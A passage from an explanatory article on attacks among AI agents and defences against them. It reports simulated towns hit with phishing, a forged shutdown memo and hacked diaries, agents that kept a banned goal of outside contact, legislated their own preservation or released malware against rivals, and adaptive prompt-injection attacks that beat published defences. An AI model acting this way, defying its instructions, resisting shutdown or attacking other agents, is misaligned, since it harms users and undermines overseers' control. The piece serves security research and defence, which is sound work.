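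The two experiments differ mainly in who started the agents' actions. On OpenClaw, a timer was supposed to activate each agent every 30 minutes, but scheduled tasks often failed to run. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. A message spreads slowly if it has to wait for a person at each hop, so Microsoft's relay game might have taken days on OpenClaw instead of minutes.

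Shapira and colleagues point out that one concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. That is a fair defence of case studies, including Microsoft's. But twenty people who are looking for failures and can drop whatever doesn't work will produce a collection of successful attacks. Neither study shows how often an ordinary attacker would succeed or whether one model is safer than another.

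### Eight simulated towns

The New York start-up Emergence AI came closer to comparing models. In an experiment that began on 29 June 2026, it built eight simulated towns with the same ten agent profiles and changed only the models. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes the setup. Seven towns ran on one model each: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth mixed several models. The agents had more than 120 tools, could read real news, and had to earn or steal credits to stay active.

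The company left the towns alone at first, then attacked them three times through the agents' mailboxes and the town noticeboard:

- From day four, it sent three waves of messages offering free credits to any agent that ran some code. The first came from an unknown sender with a link, and the second appeared to come from a fellow resident. The third contained the instructions themselves, to reach agents that had not followed the links.
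- On day ten, a forged memo from the town hall announced that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town.
- On day thirteen, a search tool appeared that let agents read one another's private diaries and notes. The company said openly that the access came from a hack, so the test was what agents would do with it.

No town got through all three attacks. In all seven towns that lasted long enough to face the first, agents recognised the threat and warned the others, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Some agents kept using the malicious content anyway, and a few saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. Techno-Science notes that a check straight after the attack could have missed this.

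Microsoft's agents had mostly failed by trusting the wrong party, but the agents in the towns could fail even after identifying the threat correctly. This may be because they stored the warning and the malicious address in the same memory, and a later search retrieved the address without the warning. The published accounts don't establish this, but it would explain why the danger returned after two days.

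In every town, some agents acted on the forged memo before anyone checked it, although all the agents could read the news. Within 78 minutes, the agents in the Gemini town passed a law to preserve their legacy, and they later abolished the central bank. In the DeepSeek town, several agents investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false story kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to reject the memo publicly.

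These differences are weak evidence about the models. Ten agents in one town read the same noticeboard and react to one another, so they count as one trial of a model rather than ten. If the first agent to read the memo had checked it, the whole town might have behaved differently. Emergence AI would have to run many towns per model to separate real differences from chance.

The study is usually summarized as 80 agents in eight towns over 16 days, but two of the towns ran for different lengths of time. The mixed town ran for 21 days. The Grok town shut down on day four after all its agents ran out of energy, so only the other seven towns provide evidence about resistance to the attacks.

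Another episode suggests that an idea can be hard to remove once a group has adopted it. Without any attack prompting them, the Claude agents studied their economy and concluded that they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, opened public channels and received replies from four people. Inc. Russia reports that the goal survived four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the agents' system instructions. When the company cut off outside contact, the agents took a collective vow of silence, and the number of messages between them fell by about 81 percent. If an attacker had planted the goal, deleting the original message would have done little to remove it.

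### Agents and people on public networks

On public networks, the agents belong to strangers and no experimenter is in charge. The best known is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that admits only AI agents and registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. One person can register many agents, so that figure is not a count of independent participants. Microsoft Research also mentions an unnamed early agents-only network that attracted tens of thousands of agents within days and soon filled with spam and scams.

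People were behind many of the attempts. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes an analysis by a researcher named Riegler, which found many agents on Moltbook tasked with scamming or hacking other bots. A person had sent each agent to the site, most likely with instructions on what to say or how to behave. A count of attempted scams doesn't show how many worked or how much any victim lost.

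Evidence that agents start attacks on their own comes from tests. In one by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, described in *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*, copies of Claude with conflicting goals independently concluded that they were under attack and released self-replicating malware against one another. Another example is the agent in the British tests that invented online identities. An agent could therefore come up with a Sybil attack or a worm without a person suggesting it, but these tests don't show that this happened in the Moltbook scams.

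Moltbook also gives some reason to doubt that agents elsewhere would behave as they did on Microsoft's platform. Science News reports that Moltbook has no consistent influencers and that votes and comments don't affect its bots. It also cites a researcher named Li as saying that the bots don't change over time. On Microsoft's platform, by contrast, a popular post seems to have changed how other agents replied to attacks. This could be because Microsoft's agents kept a persistent context and could lose tools if their scores fell.

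If Li is right about the public networks, a privacy manifesto would do little good there, and a smear would probably do less harm. A scam or a relay message would still be dangerous, because each victim has to comply only once.

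## Defences that apply across settings

Most of the defences described so far, such as the passing rule for KataGo or the hidden price levels on an exchange, suit a single setting. Others could work almost anywhere. A developer can train an agent against varied opponents and limit what it can do once someone has fooled it. A platform can tie each agent to a responsible person, and can slow down or isolate agents that spread an attack.

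### Training against a pool of opponents

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. Population-based training uses a pool of other opponents instead. In Laser Tag, Czempin and Gleave used opponents that differed only in their starting points. They alternated between training every opponent against a fixed copy of the agent and training the agent against fixed copies of all the opponents. An attacker needed almost twice as much training to beat an agent that had faced 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play.

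Different starting points don't guarantee different strategies. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that chooses new opponents more deliberately, called policy-space response oracles. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a best response. The method works as follows:

1. Give each player a pool containing one policy, which moves at random.
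2. Play every policy in one pool against every policy in the other, and record the average results in a table.
3. Solve the game in that table as if no other policies existed. The solution says how often each player should use each policy in its pool.
4. For each player, train a new policy to do as well as possible against the other player's mix.
5. Add the new policies to the pools and go back to step 2.

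If both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, the pools grow like this:

| Pool | Solution within the pool | Best response to it | Average loss to that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | None gains anything | 0 |

Here the method has to find every strategy in the game before it reaches an unexploitable mix, which is easy with three strategies but impossible in Go. The computation also grows quickly, because each new policy needs its own training run and has to play every policy in the other player's pool. With 100 policies per player, the table of results has 10,000 entries.

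Another problem is that step 3 ignores everything outside the pool. In the second row of the table, always playing paper solves the game between rock and paper but loses every round to scissors. A mix of one-third rock and two-thirds paper would lose at most a third of a point per round, on average, to any strategy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that, for any rule that uses only results within the pool, there are games of every size in which the method either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of those games, a rule with full information would need only a few additions. Their version trains several candidates and keeps the one that would leave the enlarged pool least exploitable. In several benchmark games, it found less exploitable strategies than earlier versions did with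 the same amount of play.

The proof covers games built to be difficult and assumes exact best responses. Real training finds only approximate ones, so a pool can also lack a strategy because the search missed it. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents an agent needs depends more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions it has. Go has many variants of the circular attack and appears to need a large pool. In negotiation, nobody can list all the stories a dishonest negotiator might tell.

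*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI applied the idea to prompt injection. An attacking model can write in one place, such as a search result or email that a defending model will read. It can try out drafts on the defender before submitting a final one. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Both models then learn from the result. When the attacker trained against a single defender, it often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Against several defenders with different strengths, it learned to look for each one's weakness. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks narrowed in a similar way when only the attacker was learning.

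OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. On kinds of attack and task left out of that training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of attacks. In a separate exercise based on a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. These are the company's own figures, and the second test used the same attacker that had supplied the training attacks. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, as researchers did with the humanoid runner and KataGo. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns, the kind an adversarial negotiator uses.

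The method takes a lot of computation. Training GPT-Red took about as much as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models. Czempin and Gleave argue that a defender can often manage this because it has more computing power than most attackers and can limit how often outsiders query the agent. A defender can't limit queries if the model is open, since anyone can run it privately as often as they like.

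### Knowing who is behind an agent

The three false auditors on Microsoft's platform succeeded partly because their victims could not tell that one party controlled all three accounts. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an outsider should be able to verify, before dealing with an agent, that it is an AI, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has that person's permission for the action in question.

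*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential for this purpose. The responsible person issues it to one agent, for particular actions and a limited time, and can revoke it early if the agent misbehaves. But a credential is useful only if the other side can check it, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that vendors are already building incompatible systems. Designers also disagree about what an agent's identity should be. Some would treat the agent as software labelled with its model and provider, some would derive its identity from its user's login, and others would give each agent its own portable identity.

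Even a perfect credential does not show whether someone has fooled the agent that holds it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes this as the confused-deputy problem, in which an attacker gets a correctly authenticated agent to use its powers against the wrong target. If a manipulated assistant orders ten shares, the broker can still confirm that the order came from the right assistant and that its user allows it to trade. Adversaries can have valid credentials too. The remote research agent in Unit 42's demonstration could have belonged to a registered company.

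A platform can also make accounts costly to misuse by charging a refundable deposit for each one. Suppose an attacker opens *n* accounts with a deposit of *D* each, earns *G* from the attack, and loses all the deposits with probability *q*. Its expected profit is

G − q · n · D

The table uses invented figures for a three-account attack that earns $60 and has a 50 percent chance of being caught.

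| Deposit per account | Expected loss of deposits | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $60 |
| $20 | $30 | $30 |
| $40 | $60 | $0 |
| $50 | $75 | −$15 |

A deposit that accounts lose when caught deceiving other agents stops working if the same accounts can reach many victims before anyone notices. If they deceive 100 agents and earn $2 from each, they make $200 and still profit after losing a $50 deposit. So a platform also has to limit how many agents one account can contact. A deposit does little against an attacker who wants to do damage rather than make money, and an innocent user could lose their deposit if a false accusation is believed.

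Deposits and mandatory identification also burden honest users. A deposit of $50 per agent would tie up $5,000 for a developer with 100 agents, an amount that a large company would barely notice and a student could not afford. Mandatory identification would exclude people who have no accepted documents or who have good reasons to stay anonymous. The platform could hide owners' names from other users and reveal them only after a complaint, but it would then have to protect a list of names that is worth stealing.

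Records of who told whom what raise the same problem. Such a record would have exposed the "onboarding buddy" attack, in which an innocent intermediary collected someone's medical schedule and passed it on. But if the record included the messages' contents, it would also contain the schedule.

### Limits that hold when the agent is fooled

Ordinary software can block a bad deal even when the agent has accepted every lie behind it. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in negotiations between a language-model seller and 50 hostile buyers. Some buyers invented a personal crisis to get a lower price, while others tried to move the payment off the platform or planted false instructions. The rest refused to say what they wanted or wasted time. The seller's minimum price was $90 and the buyer's maximum was $120.

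A separate program checked each action the seller proposed before it took effect. It compared the action with the price floor, the seller's permissions and a set of privacy rules, then approved it, revised it, blocked it or referred it to a higher authority. If the seller offered $85, for example, the program changed it to $90. With GPT-5.4 as the seller and no checks, 94 percent of negotiations ended in a deal, but the seller broke a rule in 88 percent of them. With the checks, 96 percent ended in a deal and the seller broke no rules.

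A second experiment compared the full program with simpler versions:

| Protection | Negotiations with a violation | Deals without a violation | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Rules in the seller's prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Price floor only | 42% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Full checks, blocking only | 0% | 60% | 8.5 |
| Full checks, with revised offers | 0% | 94% | 3.1 |

Reminding the seller of the rules did not help. A price floor helped considerably but left many violations, presumably because a seller can respect the floor and still promise an unauthorised refund. Blocking alone prevented violations but also prevented many deals, because the seller was not given an acceptable offer to replace the blocked one.

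The program stopped at least one action in 94 percent of negotiations with GPT-5.4 as the seller, 82 percent with Gemini 3.1 and 60 percent with Qwen 3.5. These rates don't measure the share of attacks it caught. The rate may be lower with Qwen because Qwen proposed fewer forbidden actions, or because the program missed more of them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that indirect wording could get past the checks, and they don't give separate results for each type of buyer.

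The checks lowered GPT-5.4's average reward from 26.95 to 18.39, but this comparison makes the unprotected seller look better than it was, because sales below the floor scored zero instead of counting as losses. When the gap between the floor and the buyer's limit was narrow, the unprotected seller did slightly better even on the study's stricter measures.

A buyer that works out the floor could push every deal down to it. At $90, each sale would pass the check, but the seller would get none of the $30 surplus. Shi and colleagues mention this risk but did not test it. Their program might help such a buyer, because a seller that answers every low offer with exactly $90 reveals its floor. Revising offers to a higher price would hide the floor better, but some honest buyers with tight budgets would no longer be able to buy.

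Spending caps on single purchases have a similar weakness, because a payment trap can charge less than the cap. A cap on total daily spending would at least limit the loss, as would a separate cap for sellers the agent has not dealt with before.

Separating permissions limits what a fooled agent can reach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, identifies three abilities that are dangerous in combination: reading private data, reading untrusted content and communicating with outsiders. One proposal is never to give an agent all three. The agents in Microsoft's relay game had all three, and if they had lacked any one, they could not have given a stranger's message access to their principals' wallet data. But an assistant that answers email needs all three. For these cases, the brief suggests narrower limits,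 such as reading mail only from trusted senders or writing only to approved addresses.

The brief also describes CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language and tracks where each piece of data came from. This prevents the agent from treating text on a web page as a command. It should be less effective against a false claim of an award in a seller's description, because the claim sways the agent's choice without giving it any instruction.

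An agent can ask a person to approve large or irreversible commitments. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through such requests without reading them, which creates only the appearance of oversight. Agents that work in parallel and influence one another also produce too many actions for anyone to review individually. The Forum suggests interrupting people only for consequential, sensitive or uncertain actions. The request must also show the actual terms of the commitment, because an agent that believes a false story will repeat it when explaining why the user should approve.

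### What a platform can limit and observe

A forwarding limit slows an attack that spreads from agent to agent because it lowers *k*, the number of agents each victim contacts. Each victim leads to an average of R = k · p new victims, where *p* is the share of contacted agents that comply. If *p* is 20 percent, a limit of four contacts instead of ten cuts R from 2 to 0.8. An outbreak that starts with one victim then compromises about five agents on average, including the first, before it dies out.

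The same limit does little if agents nearly always comply. At 90 percent compliance, a message that each victim forwards to only one other agent still reaches about ten agents on average, and the relay message on Microsoft's platform needed only one recipient at a time. The platform could also limit how many times agents may pass on a request, but it would have to recognise the request after an agent had rewritten it. Limits also have to cover every channel, since the wait between forum posts did not stop the relay message.

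Quarantine isolates victims before they can spread the attack. If the platform isolates a share *d* of victims in time, R becomes k · p · (1 − d), so an outbreak that would otherwise double at each step dies out only if the platform isolates more than half of victims in time. The relay message spread in minutes, so software would have to make most of these decisions. It would sometimes isolate agents that had not been compromised, and an attacker could try to trigger a quarantine to disable a rival.

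Releasing an agent is also risky. The Frontier Model Forum notes that malicious text can stay in an agent's memory and affect its decisions long after the original source has gone. This may have happened in one of the simulated towns. A platform can restore the agent's memory from an earlier copy, but the agent then loses any legitimate work it has recorded since.

The platform's operator can see patterns that no single victim can, such as three supposedly independent auditors contacting the same agents within seconds of one another. Schroeder de Witt argues that monitoring has a fundamental limit, because agents can hide coordination in messages that look exactly like ordinary ones. The attacks on Microsoft's platform were much cruder, so monitoring could probably have caught several of them, though the operator would have had to read private messages.

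### Testing by an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can look far stronger than it is if the attacker in the test doesn't adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it. Their automated attacks repeatedly wrote candidate prompts, scored the protected model's responses and improved the most promising prompts. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

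Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on its user's request. Spotlighting marks or alters untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from trusted instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1 percent for a fixed set of known attacks, but an adaptive search raised them above 95 percent for both defences. People in an online competition with more than 500 participants also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, which repeating the user's request does not protect against.

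In conventional computer security, designers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works, because designs leak and an attacker who can use the product can learn about its defences by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would cost. Their results don't show that every attack would be worth the money. An expensive attack makes little sense against one small purchase, but it could pay off against a model that handles millions of them.

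Adaptive testing can also show progress. Meta-SecAlign, one of the 12 defences, trains a model on simulated attacks. *SecPO* (2026) changes what that training rewards and adds attacks generated during training. The most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3 percent of the time against the new model, compared with 94.0 percent against Meta-SecAlign. However, the new model's developers ran the tests themselves, and they published the model only this month, so outsiders have had little time to design an attack specifically for it.

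The negotiation checks have been tested only against hostile buyers that followed profiles written in advance. An adaptive buyer could search for the price floor or for wording that the program misses. A test of a whole platform should likewise let the attacker open new accounts, spread messages across channels and stay just below each limit.

### Guidance and liability

In a June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends human approval, restricted permissions, and hard limits outside the model. It argues for the hard limits because developers should not rely on detecting prompt injection. The Forum considers agent identity an open problem because existing login systems assume predictable software acting for a single authenticated party. It also says the field lacks standard adversarial tests.

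According to the brief, the general security frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are still useful for protecting the computers that agents run on, but its Cybersecurity Framework was not designed for today's agents. NIST has asked for advice on securing agents, and Anthropic sent a response in March 2026. OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications in December 2025 and has a separate guide to threats in multi-agent systems.

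None of this guidance binds private companies by itself, although a contract or regulator can require them to follow it. Laws against fraud and market manipulation do bind the people who run adversarial agents, but these laws can be hard to apply when an agent found the harmful tactic on its own. In spoofing cases, for example, the problem is proving intent.

The guidance also leaves open who pays when an agent is deceived. The Frontier Model Forum calls security a shared responsibility and assigns tasks to developers, deployers, toolmakers, outside services and users, but it does not assign liability for losses. The adversary's owner is the obvious one to hold liable, if the victim can find them. Otherwise the loss stays with the victim's principal unless a contract or court shifts it to someone else. A case can be made for holding the user liable for choosing the agent's permissions, the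 developer for not training it better, or the platform if it let one person open three accounts. In the onboarding attack, the agent that extracted the private details belonged to a person who did not know it was doing so.
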